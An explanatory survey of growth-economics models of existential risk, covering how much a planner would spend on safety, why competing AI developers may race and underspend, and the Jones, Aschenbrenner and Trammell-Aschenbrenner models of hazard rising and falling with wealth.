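# Growth models of existential risk and the shortfall in safety spending under competition

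## What a planner would spend on safety and why competing developers may spend less

An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity, or ruin people's lives so thoroughly that they never recover. Growth theory is the branch of economics that studies how consumption rises over decades as technology improves. Over the past decade or so, a small literature has combined the two by adding to growth models the possibility that the technology that makes people richer also ends the economy. Its main question is how much consumption a society should give up to make that less likely.

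Most of these models take the standpoint of a planner, an imagined decision-maker who sets spending to maximize the welfare of everyone the model counts. The planner's choice of safety spending, speed or risk is a benchmark for judging what real decision-makers do. In artificial intelligence, these are mostly a handful of rival companies. Each has reasons to depart from the planner's choice, and the size of the departure is the safety gap.

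### The planner's choice

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) presents a compact version of the planner's problem. A typical person divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x. Some years later, there is a one-time risk, with probability δ(x), that everyone dies. More safety spending lowers this probability. If people survive, V is the typical person's total well-being over the rest of their life. It is multiplied by a discount factor β, slightly below one, because it lies in the future.

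Each extra dollar of safety costs the well-being that the dollar would have bought as consumption. In return it trims the chance of losing the future, and that is worth the reduction in risk times the value of the future. The first dollars are usually the best ones, since they go to the most effective measures and people barely miss them. Later dollars buy less safety and hurt more. The planner stops where cost and benefit meet:

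u′(c) = −δ′(x) · βV

Here u′(c) is marginal utility, the extra well-being from one more unit of consumption, and −δ′(x) is the fall in the probability of extinction from one more unit of safety spending. If even the first dollar spent on safety takes away more well-being than it protects, because the risk is tiny or the spending barely reduces it, the planner spends nothing.

Nobody can observe V directly, so economists estimate it in money using the value of a statistical life. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture on the Australian Treasury's website, calculates this value by multiplying what people will pay to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying by 1,000. If they will pay $10,000, the value of a statistical life is $10 million, which is roughly the figure US agencies use when they write safety rules. Jones calculates that, at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death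 is worth $100,000 to the average American. This is more than a year's output per person because the payment protects perhaps forty years of life.

The same figure can be used with the planner's equation to decide how much to spend. Dividing both sides by u′(c) expresses the value of the future in dollars, and the planner should keep spending as long as one more dollar from every person lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in ten million. In a country of 300 million people, that means spending up to $300 million for a one-in-ten-million reduction.

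This number may be too low for two reasons. First, Jones's baseline counts only people alive today, and giving any weight to later generations raises V and the planner's spending with it. Second, the number comes from choices about small personal risks. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, an earlier paper on how much extinction risk AI-driven growth could justify, Jones (2023) concedes that this kind of welfare sum treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as exactly as bad as a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies. Many people feel that the second is much worse. If they are right, the standard figure understates what a planner should spend.

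### How the value of life rises with consumption

Whether a rich society should spend a larger share of its income on safety than a poor one depends on how fast marginal utility falls. The usual utility function in these models has one parameter for this, the curvature γ (gamma), which some papers write as θ:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), when γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + ln c, when γ = 1

Marginal utility is then c^(−γ). Doubling consumption reduces the value of an extra dollar by half if γ is 1, the logarithmic case, and by three quarters if γ is 2. The constant ū sets the level of utility from being alive, relative to death, which has a utility of zero. The constant is necessary because without it, when γ is 2, utility is negative at every level of consumption, so death would always be preferable to life.

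From this function comes the ratio that drives most of the later results:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

The numerator is the well-being from a year of life, and the denominator is a year's consumption multiplied by the well-being that the last dollar adds. So v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. For the United States, Jones divides $10 million by forty remaining years of life to get $250,000 a year, then divides that by consumption of about $40,000 per person to get a v of about 6.

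How fast v rises with consumption depends on the utility function. If today's consumption is set to 1, logarithmic utility makes u′(c) · c always 1, so v(c) = ū + ln c, which rises slowly, and ū has to be 6 to match today's value. With γ at 2, utility is ū − 1/c and u′(c) · c is 1/c, so v(c) = ūc − 1, which rises linearly, and ū has to be 7.

| Consumption per person | v(c), γ = 1 | A year of life, γ = 1 | v(c), γ = 2 | A year of life, γ = 2 |
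|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today ($40,000) | 6 | $240,000 | 6 | $240,000 |
| Double ($80,000) | 6.7 | $535,000 | 13 | $1.04 million |
| Ten times ($400,000) | 8.3 | $3.3 million | 69 | $27.6 million |

The right-hand column reflects how much less people with ten times the money sacrifice when they give up a dollar, not lives a hundred times as good. With γ at 2, their utility rises only from 6 to 6.9, and no amount of consumption could lift it past 7. They would trade far more consumption for a year of life that is about as good as before, because an extra dollar of consumption now adds almost nothing to their utility.

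Willingness to pay for safety rises as consumption grows, which is called the wealth effect. Take a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a year of life. At today's consumption, a person would give up about 0.6 percent of the year's consumption to remove it. At ten times today's consumption, they would give up about 0.8 percent with logarithmic utility and nearly 7 percent with γ = 2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) write in *Existential Risk and Growth* that "safety is a luxury," in the economist's sense of a good that takes a growing share of the budget as people get richer.

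Estimates of the effect's strength depend to an uncomfortable degree on assumptions. The data fix v only for the average American today, and all rows of the table below the first are extrapolations from the formula. Both columns fit that one data point equally well, but at ten times today's consumption they differ by a factor of eight.

### Risk that builds up over time

The single gamble in the planner's equation is a simplification. Many models let danger run continuously, and describe it by a hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Papers write it as δ or λ. Adding the hazard rate up over time gives the cumulative risk, and the cumulative risk fixes the probability of survival:

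probability of survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) considers a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year. The cumulative risk is 0.12, the probability of survival is about 0.89, and the chance of catastrophe is about 11 percent. The chance is below 12 percent because a catastrophe can occur in a later month only if none occurred earlier. The difference is trivial over one year, but over ten years at the same hazard the cumulative risk is 1.2, which cannot be a probability, and the chance of catastrophe is about 70 percent.

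If the hazard rate stays at any constant level above zero, cumulative risk grows without limit and the probability of surviving forever is zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that long-run survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls toward zero fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite.

### Why a developer departs from the planner

Jones's spending model has no companies in it, but the paper closes by observing that AI labs' actions have large effects on everyone else, which an unregulated market almost certainly handles badly. The $300 million example helps explain why. A planner would spend that sum to remove a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction, because 300 million people would each gain a dollar's worth of safety. A purely selfish person who paid the whole $300 million would get one dollar of benefit.

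Similarly, a developer deciding how careful to be has no financial reason to count the part of the danger it adds that falls on others. This is the hazard externality. Models differ on who the others are. In Gan's model they are the rival labs, because a catastrophe destroys every lab's future earnings and each lab weighs only its own. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that likewise lose only their future profits in a disaster. It notes that firms would find it easier to slow down if they took any of the wider social loss into account.

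Developers also gain from deploying before a rival. Early users supply data that improve the product, and customers who have built their work around one system are reluctant to switch, so the first firm to deploy can keep a larger share of the market. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a firm that puts more of its resources into speed is more likely to be first but has less left for safety. Even a developer that bore all the harm it caused would still have this incentive, because being early lets it take business from a rival. That part of the gain is zero for developers as a group, since one firm's gain is another's loss.

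Companies do not always release products too early, because a firm ignores benefits to others as well as harm to others. The ignored benefit is whatever the product is worth to customers beyond the price they pay. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that, for a firm without rivals, the two omissions cancel when they are proportional. A firm that pays for a tenth of the harm and collects a tenth of the benefit weighs the two in the same ratio as society would, so it releases its product at the right time. With two firms, each may wait too long, hoping to learn from the other's release. These results matter less for extinction than for ordinary accidents, because a firm can lose at most everything it owns, which is a tiny fraction of the harm from extinction.

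### The planner and the coordinated industry

Rival developers end up in an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers compete for a prize worth $100 billion, or $90 billion after a long delay, and that a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. Each can race, go at a steady pace, or go slowly.

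| Both developers choose | Months to arrival | Chance of catastrophe | Expected joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 18 | 15% | $85 billion |
| Steady | 24 | 5% | $95 billion |
| Slow | 36 | 1% | $89 billion |

At a steady pace, each developer has an even chance of winning the prize and expects $47.5 billion. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises to 60 percent and the chance of catastrophe rises to 10 percent. It then expects $54 billion, while its rival's expectation drops to $36 billion. The rival does better by racing too, in which case each expects $42.5 billion. Neither then gains by slowing down alone, because returning to the steady pace would reduce its expectation to $36 billion, and going slowly would reduce it further.

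If the two developers could sign a binding agreement, they would choose the steady pace. They would then be a coordinated industry, meaning developers who choose jointly to maximize their own total payoff. A planner would also count the effects on everyone else. Suppose survival is worth $100 trillion to people outside the two firms, which is about $12,500 per person and absurdly low compared with $10 million. Suppose also that waiting another year costs them $1 trillion in delayed benefits. Moving from the steady pace to the slow one cuts the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points, which is worth $4 trillion to them. The planner would choose the slow pace because this benefit exceeds the cost of delay and the industry's much smaller loss of about $6 billion.

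The literature does not use these labels consistently. The "social planner" in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race to build human-level AI, maximizes the joint payoff of the players in the race, so it is equivalent to a coordinated industry. Gan compares racing labs with a common rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff, and notes that this is not a social optimum because it leaves out consumers' benefits and outsiders' losses. Choi and colleagues distinguish competition, joint profit and social welfare throughout. The gap between competition and a coordinated industry measures only the damage caused by rivalry, and excludes any damage the developers would still do if they coordinated perfectly.

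### Money, speed and probability

A safety gap can be measured in money that developers fail to spend, months by which they arrive too soon, or percentage points added to the chance of catastrophe. In the invented example, racing developers arrive 18 months earlier than the planner would choose, which adds 14 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. They arrive 6 months earlier than a coordinated industry would, which adds 10 points. A third of the delay therefore removes most of the added risk, so the gap in months is a poor guide to the gap in risk. The example has no spending gap because developers choose a pace but not a safety budget.

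Real models have the same limitation. Jones's model gives its answer as a share of national income and has no variable for speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, so the firms can choose only how fast to go. In Gan's model, three racing labs take 18 months to complete a stretch of development that would take 69 months under a common rule. Gan also reports how the two cases differ in research effort and catastrophe probability, but holds the share of computing power that goes to safety constant.

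Converting one measure into another requires a theory of how spending or delay lowers the hazard, and the models differ on this. Delay can even increase the total risk if dangerous systems are already in use and nobody is learning how to make them safer, because it prolongs exposure to them.

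## The first growth models to divide research between consumption and safety

The wealth effect makes a richer society willing to pay more for safety, but people can only buy safety that someone has invented. Time a chemist spends on a vaccine is time not spent on better paint, so safety depends partly on what researchers choose to study. Jones (2013) built a growth model around that choice in *Life and Growth*, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2016. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, adapted the model to risks that could end humanity.

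### Growth as Russian roulette

Jones opens with a simpler model, which he compares to Russian roulette. Each generation lives for one period and decides only whether to do research. Research usually succeeds and raises consumption by a fraction g, but with a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills the generation. A generation that does no research keeps its consumption c for certain. The next generation arrives either way, so the disaster does not cause extinction.

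Research is worthwhile if

(1−π) · u′(c) · g · c > π · u(c)

The left side is the well-being that growth adds if research succeeds. The right side is the well-being of a whole period of life, multiplied by the chance of losing it. Dividing both sides by u′(c) · c brings back v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption:

g > π/(1−π) · v(c)

Since g and π are constants, whether research stays worthwhile depends on whether v(c) keeps rising. With γ below 1, Jones's version of v(c) is constant, so if research is ever worthwhile, it always is. With γ at 1 or above, v(c) rises without limit. Eventually people are so rich that even a tiny risk of disaster is not worth taking, and growth stops.

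The point at which research should stop depends heavily on γ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's research raises consumption by 2 percent and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing disaster. Research is then worthwhile until v(c) rises from today's value of 6 to about 20. If γ is 2, this happens when consumption is about three times today's level, which takes 55 years at 2 percent growth. If utility is logarithmic (γ = 1), it happens at about a million times today's level, which takes about 700 years.

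### Two kinds of research

In the roulette model, the only way to be safer is to stop inventing things. Jones's fuller model adds a second kind of research, which produces ideas that save lives. Workers use one stock of ideas, A, to make consumption goods and another, B, to make life-saving goods, such as drugs, airbags and pollution scrubbers. The two stocks grow by the same rule:

new consumption ideas per year = S_A^λ · A^φ

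new life-saving ideas per year = S_B^λ · B^φ

Here S_A and S_B are the numbers of scientists in each field. The parameter φ is below 1, which means that a field needs ever more scientists to keep its stock of ideas growing at the same rate. Life-saving goods per person, h, determine the death rate:

δ = h^(−β)

One percent more life-saving goods lowers the death rate by β percent. (This β has nothing to do with the discount factor in Jones's later spending model.)

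As a benchmark, Jones first fixes the share of scientists and workers in each sector. In the long run, both kinds of goods then grow at the same rate per person, ḡ = k · n, and the death rate falls toward zero. Here n is population growth, and k combines the model's research parameters to measure how much growth a larger population of researchers produces.

A planner does not have to keep the shares fixed. To divide workers optimally, the planner follows the rule

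workers on life-saving goods / workers on consumption goods = β · (death rate) · (value of a life)

where the value of a life is again in years of consumption. A similar rule divides the scientists. As the economy grows, there are fewer deaths to prevent, but preventing each one is worth more, and the planner's choice depends on which changes faster. With fixed shares, the death rate falls at rate βḡ. If γ is above 1, the value of a life rises in proportion to c^(γ−1) in the long run, which is a rate of (γ−1)ḡ. Their product therefore grows if γ − 1 is larger than β, or

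γ > 1 + β

When this condition holds, the planner moves scientists and workers into the life-saving sector year after year, and the share left in the consumption sector shrinks toward zero. Consumption per person still grows, because population growth and new ideas more than make up for the shrinking share, but it grows more slowly than it could:

consumption growth = ḡ · [1 + β(1+k)] / [1 + (γ−1)(1+k)]

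With β at 0.25, γ at 2 and k at 1, consumption grows at half the feasible rate. Total output still grows at ḡ in the long run because life-saving goods make up a growing share of it.

When γ is below 1 + β, research shifts toward consumption instead. The wealth effect therefore shifts research toward safety only if it outweighs the progress that safety technology is already making. With logarithmic utility, growth ends in the roulette model, while in the fuller model scientists move from safety research to consumption research. Jones attributes the difference between stopping growth and slowing it to a modeling choice. In the roulette model, growth itself is dangerous, so only zero growth is safe, whereas in the fuller model the death rate depends on how many life-saving goods people have. Jones concedes that economists have little information for choosing between these assumptions.

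### Evidence from medicine

Jones needs estimates of β and γ to tell which side of the condition the real economy is on. Between 1960 and 2007, age-adjusted US death rates fell by 1.2 percent a year while real health spending rose by 4.1 percent a year. If the spending caused the whole decline, β is about 0.29, which is probably too high because other things also lowered death rates. An earlier study by Robert Hall and Jones allowed for other causes and found values between 0.10 and 0.25. Research should therefore shift toward saving lives if γ is above about 1.3.

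Most estimates of γ from financial markets and labor supply are above 1, and many are above 1.5. Two studies found that the value of life rose about twice as fast as income over time, which fits a γ of about 2. But a review of many estimates found that the value of life rises more slowly than income, which would put γ below 1 and reverse the prediction.

Jones also looks at what researchers have actually worked on:

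| Health-related share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| US research spending | 7% (1960) | about 25% (2007) |
| Research spending in eight rich countries | 9% (1991) | 16% (2006) |
| US patents | 4% (1963) | over 13% (1999) |

In a shorter summary of the work, Jones adds that US health spending rose from about 5 percent of GDP in 1960 to more than 17 percent by the early 2010s, and that the share rose in every rich country with data. The model predicts all of this when γ is above 1 + β. With plausible parameters, Jones finds that optimal consumption growth is between 33 and 79 percent of the feasible rate, averaging 56 percent.

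The evidence is suggestive at best. Health research may just follow health spending, which may be rising for other reasons. Jones warns that the health sector is an imperfect measure of safety, since it includes cosmetic surgery and leaves out fences around swimming pools. When simulating the path from today's economy to the long run, Jones sets β at 0.6, about twice the highest of these estimates, to match other facts about the United States.

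A bigger problem is that the growth of medicine is poor evidence that richer people will pay to prevent disasters that threaten everyone, although it is good evidence that they value their lives more. A patient who pays for a heart operation gets most of the benefit, so health spending can rise with income without a planner. No buyer gets most of the benefit of spending that protects everybody at once, as the $300 million example showed.

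### Making consumption dangerous

In Jones's fuller model, consumption never hurts anyone. Aschenbrenner changed this in a draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* from September 2019, which contains the equations and simulations below. The Global Priorities Institute in Oxford published the working paper in 2020. Aschenbrenner keeps Jones's two kinds of research but replaces the individual death rate with the hazard rate of a catastrophe that ends humanity:

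δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−β)

C is the economy's total consumption and H is its total output of safety goods, which range from laboratory containment to nuclear non-proliferation treaties. The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. One percent more consumption raises the hazard by ε percent, and one percent more safety output lowers it by β percent. Aschenbrenner uses totals rather than per-person amounts because the danger of a nuclear winter, for example, depends on how many warheads exist.

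If the whole economy expands so that consumption and safety output both double, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(ε−β). With ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3, the values in Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard rises by about 7 percent. To keep the hazard constant while consumption doubles, society would need about 2.5 times as much safety output.

| | Fixed share for safety | Planner, γ at most 1 | Planner, γ above 1 |
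|---|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Hazard falls to zero | Hazard falls to zero | Hazard falls to zero |
| ε moderately above β | Hazard grows without limit | Cumulative risk grows without limit | Hazard eventually falls to zero |
| ε far above β | Hazard grows without limit | Catastrophe unavoidable | Catastrophe unavoidable |

When ε is below β, growth makes a society safer even if it never raises the share of its resources going to safety. Risk falls fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite.

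When ε is moderately above β, survival depends on moving resources into safety, and γ determines whether the planner moves them fast enough. The planner lets consumption rise only while the extra consumption is worth more than the extra danger. This limits the hazard multiplied by the value of a life. In the long run the product settles at that limit, so the hazard falls as fast as the value of a life rises. With γ above 1, that rate is (γ−1) times the growth rate of consumption. If γ is 1.5 and consumption grows by 1 percent a year, the hazard falls by half a percent a year. This holds even if the planner cares little about the distant future.

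When ε is far above β, no policy works. Suppose nearly everyone works on safety and consumption per person stays flat. Better safety technology lowers the hazard by βkn percent a year, with n in percent, but a growing population raises it by (ε−β)n percent. Catastrophe is unavoidable if the increase is larger, which means

(ε−β)/β > k

Halting population growth does not help, because new ideas in this model depend on population growth. The hazard would stay high until a catastrophe occurred. Cutting consumption every year could contain the hazard, but life would eventually become worse than death.

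Aschenbrenner argues that ε is probably above β because technological danger seems to have grown along with the world economy over the past century, while the share of output spent on safety does not seem to have fallen. The argument is thin because Aschenbrenner found no good data on safety spending, and the evidence of rising danger is largely the judgment of the people who set the Doomsday Clock.

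The boundary between the moderate case and the hopeless one is just as uncertain. Estimates of k range from 0.5 to 2, and Aschenbrenner suspects that the low end is more realistic. In the simulation, (ε−β)/β is one third, so survival is possible. If β were 0.25 instead of 0.3, the ratio would be 0.6, and catastrophe would be certain if k were 0.5. Aschenbrenner calls the hopeless case "surprisingly possible" and sets it aside partly because nothing anyone did in that case would make a difference.

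### The dangerous middle period

With ε moderately above β and γ above 1, the hazard first rises and then falls. The idea comes from environmental economics, where Stokey (1998), in *Are There Limits to Growth?*, modeled pollution that rises with income and later declines. As Andreoni and Levinson (2001) explain, a poor economy in that model can use only the dirtiest technology, so pollution grows in step with income. Above a certain income, cleaner technologies become usable and pollution starts to fall. This pattern, called the environmental Kuznets curve, depends on the same wealth effect, applied to clean air instead of survival.

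The analogy with pollution is limited because humanity can benefit from a low hazard only if it survives the high hazard that comes first. Its prospects therefore depend on cumulative risk, whereas a country that has passed its pollution peak can enjoy clean air however dirty the air once was.

Aschenbrenner argues that we may now be on the rising part of the curve, in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils," when we are rich enough to have built the means of our own destruction but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. In the simulation, γ is 1.5, today's hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and about 95 percent of workers make consumption goods. The hazard keeps rising for centuries before it falls. The probability of surviving indefinitely is 19.3 percent, though this depends heavily on the assumed hazard today.

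Aschenbrenner then speeds up growth by raising population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year for 30 years, which makes the population permanently about a third larger. More people produce more ideas, and consumption per person ends up higher. At first the hazard rises faster than before, and even hundreds of years later an observer would conclude that the speed-up had made the world more dangerous. But people also sooner become rich enough to care about safety, so the hazard starts falling earlier. The probability of survival rises to 20.8 percent, and cumulative risk falls from about 1.65 to 1.57.

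The gain comes entirely from being permanently richer. When Aschenbrenner models 40 years of 2 percent population growth followed by 40 years of none, the population ends up the same size as it would have been anyway. People take the extra risk without becoming permanently more concerned about safety, and the probability of survival falls by 0.17 percentage points.

According to a summary of *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers this the best argument that the danger will pass, but objects that the model ties risk to consumption. The worst risks plausibly come from new technology, whether or not it raises consumption. In Aschenbrenner's hazard function, a laboratory that invents a deadly pathogen adds no danger until total consumption rises. Trammell and Aschenbrenner later reworked the analysis around the speed of technological development.

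### Optimal shares and fixed shares

Jones and Aschenbrenner solve for two allocations: a fixed rule, under which the shares of people in each sector never change, and the optimum for a single representative person who does not care about later generations. Neither calculates what competing firms would do. Jones notes that existential risks could make a market inefficient, but sets the question aside. He adds that a standard market equilibrium would shift research in the same direction as a planner would under the same conditions, but he does not estimate how far short it would fall. Stokey does consider how to put the optimum into practice, and finds that pollution taxes or tradable permits work better than direct regulation because they give investors the right incentives.

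Aschenbrenner concedes that safety from extinction is a global public good, so real societies probably spend less on it than is optimal. He still defends studying the optimum, because institutions will aim for it and because even perfect institutions could get no more than that from an impatient public. A commenter in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes Carl Shulman's objection that this approach treats policy as one collective decision by the whole world, when rivalry may matter more than wealth.

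The objection applies to the simulated speed-up, where faster growth improves the odds of survival only because the planner responds to greater wealth by moving people into safety work. If ε is above β and the shares stay fixed, faster growth makes every increase in the hazard come sooner, and the hazard never falls.

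## Trammell and Aschenbrenner: how risk can rise and then fall as wealth grows

In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, a dangerous invention adds no risk until people consume more. The economist Philip Trammell, then at the Global Priorities Institute, joined Aschenbrenner to rework the model so that risk depends directly on technology. They also dropped the two kinds of research. In the new model, technology improves at a given rate, and a planner decides how much of the resulting consumption to give up for safety.

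The paper's main claim has changed between versions. In the December 2024 draft, which is the source of the equations and simulation below, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that speeding up all technology together usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. In the version of December 23, 2025, they ask which growth rate minimizes risk and answer that it is "typically positive and may easily be high." The newer claim is more cautious because it allows that growth can be too fast.

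### Why standing still is dangerous

The 2024 draft begins with a model without policy. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, which includes both pathogen engineering and vaccines. Inventions may raise or lower the hazard, but it never reaches zero.

If technology stops advancing, the hazard stays constant, so catastrophe is eventually certain. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37 percent, and the chance of surviving 5,000 years is below 1 percent. Losing technology would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924, when the hazard was perhaps much lower. Humanity would then live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialization of the past century again, and with enough repeats, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

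If technology keeps advancing, cumulative risk can be added up by technology level instead of by year:

cumulative risk = sum over all technology levels of (hazard at that level × time spent there)

Faster growth shortens the time spent at each level of technology without changing the annual hazard at that level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world must spend 25 years at a hazard of 0.1 percent, 50 years at 0.3 percent and 25 more at 0.1 percent, after which the danger is over. Cumulative risk is 0.2, and the probability of survival is 82 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, cumulative risk falls to 0.1 and the probability of survival rises to 90 percent. In year 20, however, the hazard is 0.3 percent in the faster world and 0.1 percent in the slower one, so anyone comparing the two in that year alone would conclude that growth had tripled the danger.

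In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this reverses a common view of who should want to delay dangerous technology. People who care mostly about the next few decades may have a reason to delay it, while people who care about humanity's long-run survival do not.

The argument works only if the world eventually becomes safe. If the hazard never falls toward zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and a temporary acceleration changes only its date. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make long-run survival possible. For example, if the hazard is 1/A, where A is the level of technology, cumulative risk is infinite when A grows in proportion to time but finite when it grows with the square of time.

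Nothing so far gives a reason to expect that humanity will become safe, and the value of reducing risk today depends heavily on whether it will. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that a high level of existential risk makes reducing it less valuable. If the hazard stayed at 0.1 percent a year forever, humanity could expect to last another 1,000 years. Removing all of this year's risk would add only one year, because the same risk would return next year. At a constant hazard of 1 percent, humanity could expect to last 100 years, and lowering this year's risk by the same tenth of a percentage point would add only about five weeks. Reducing risk today therefore has enormous value only if the danger will soon pass.

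Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with Thorstad that people who believe in a "time of perils" have mostly asserted it without much defense. They try to defend it with a model of a planner.

### The planner's trade-off

In the version with a planner, A is the most that people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety. The planner chooses x, the fraction of this that they actually consume:

C = A · x

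Setting x below 1 could mean banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

One percent more technology raises the hazard by α percent if x stays the same, and cutting consumption by 1 percent lowers it by β percent. This β differs from those in the earlier models. If β is 2, giving up the first tenth of consumption lowers the hazard by 19 percent. Giving up a second tenth removes another 17 percent of the original hazard, so safety spending has diminishing returns.

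The model also requires β to be larger than α. Since x is C/A, the hazard can be written as

δ = δ̄ · A^(α−β) · C^β

A society that holds its consumption constant and devotes all further progress to safety becomes safer over time if β is larger. If β is smaller, it could prevent a catastrophe only by continually reducing its consumption.

This hazard function responds to Thorstad's objection that the 2020 model tied risk to consumption. Here technology raises the hazard directly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that this answers the objection, and it does answer it as stated. But safety still comes from giving up consumption, and the condition on β guarantees that doing so reduces risk enough at every level of technology. The model would not describe a world where anyone could make a deadly pathogen at home and no feasible cut in consumption could stop them.

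The older approach had some merit, since knowing how to build a nuclear weapon kills nobody until someone builds one. The new function also allows for this, because choosing x can include banning the use of a technology, and the hazard falls to zero as x falls to zero, however much people know.

To find the best x, the planner compares the benefit of slightly higher consumption with the cost of slightly higher risk. Let v be the value of civilization, meaning the expected well-being of the whole future, discounted at a rate ρ per year. Raising x by 1 percent raises consumption by 1 percent and the hazard by β percent. The benefit and the cost are equal when

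C^(1−γ) = β · δ · v

The left side is consumption multiplied by marginal utility, and the right side is the increase in the hazard multiplied by what a catastrophe would destroy.

While people are poor, the left side is larger even when x is 1. The planner then gives up nothing, and the hazard rises by α percent for every 1 percent of growth. As people get richer, marginal utility falls and the future becomes more valuable. Sacrifices begin when technology reaches the level at which

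A^(1−γ) = β · δ̄ · A^α · v

From then on, the planner keeps the two sides of the first-order condition equal by choosing

x = [β · δ̄ · A^(α+γ−1) · v]^(−1/(β+γ−1))

If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so v does too. It levels off at 1/(ρ(γ−1)). Once v is nearly constant, the hazard falls at (γ−1) times the growth rate of consumption, as in the 2020 model. Combining this with the hazard function gives the long-run growth rates, where g is the growth rate of technology:

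| | Long-run growth rate | Value in the published simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction consumed, x | −g(α+γ−1)/(β+γ−1) | −1.2% a year |
| Consumption, C | g(β−α)/(β+γ−1) | 0.8% a year |
| Hazard rate, δ | −g(β−α)(γ−1)/(β+γ−1) | −0.4% a year |

The fraction consumed shrinks toward zero, but technology grows faster than the fraction shrinks, so people still get richer. For some other hazard functions, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the planner eventually stops consumption growth.

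### Why survival requires γ above 1

Rearranging the first-order condition gives the hazard that the planner accepts:

δ = C^(1−γ) / (β · v)

When γ is above 1, the numerator shrinks exponentially as consumption grows, while v levels off. The hazard therefore falls exponentially, cumulative risk is finite, and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely, even if the planner discounts the future heavily.

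With γ equal to 1, utility is logarithmic and the top is always 1. Logarithmic utility rises by the same amount each year when consumption grows at a steady rate, so v grows in proportion to time and the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t. This is too slow to stop the probability of survival from approaching zero. With the simulation's other values, that probability would eventually halve with every doubling of the elapsed time.

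When γ is below 1, the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate, so the hazard settles at a constant level, about 0.5 percent a year if γ is 0.5. In that case, growth can shorten humanity's expected future, because a poor society that stagnated at a much lower hazard would probably last longer.

So a planner with γ at or below 1 knowingly chooses a path on which catastrophe is certain, because the benefits of getting richer have no limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite macroeconomic evidence that γ is above 1. But the review of value-of-life estimates that counts against Jones's prediction about research would put γ below 1. In this model, that would mean humanity had no chance of surviving indefinitely.

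A γ above 1 is not sufficient if growth slows down too much. Suppose technology grows in proportion to t^k instead of exponentially. Survival is then possible only if

k > (β+γ−1) / [(β−α)(γ−1)]

(The December 2024 draft has α−β in place of β−α, apparently a misprint, since α−β would make the limit negative.) With the simulation's values, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time, which means a growth rate above 5 percent a year in year 100 and above 0.5 percent in year 1,000.

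### The published simulation

The simulation sets ρ and g at 2 percent a year, γ at 1.5, α at 1 and β at 2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest treating its first year as 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers became possible, so that year 75 is 2024. They choose the remaining values so that a year of life in 2024 is worth four years of consumption, and the hazard in that year is about 0.1 percent.

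The hazard keeps rising until about year 100, or 2049, when it reaches roughly 0.18 percent a year. The planner then begins to give up consumption, and the hazard starts to fall. In the long run it falls by 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. The probability of surviving indefinitely from 2024 onward is about 65 percent.

This corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 0.43. Only about 0.035 of it builds up before the peak, because risk rises for just 25 more years and then falls slowly over centuries.

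Next comes a sudden leap forward in 2024 that gives the world the technology it would otherwise have had in 2034. Everything afterward happens ten years sooner, so humanity skips the risk of one decade:

risk avoided = 0.001 × (e^0.2 − 1) / 0.02 ≈ 0.011

The probability of survival rises by about 1.1 percent of 65 percent, or 0.7 percentage points.

Expecting a lasting increase in growth also makes the future worth more to people, so a planner who is already making sacrifices makes larger ones immediately. Still, patience affects risk more than wealth does in this simulation. Late in the path, permanently doubling the level of technology lowers the hazard at any given date by about 13 percent, while halving the discount rate lowers it by about 43 percent. Wealth would have the larger effect only if γ were above 3.

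In the simulation, the planner spends nothing on safety until about 2049, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge may be unappealing. They show that if the first sacrifices for safety are extremely effective, the planner always makes some, and the hazard can still rise before it falls.

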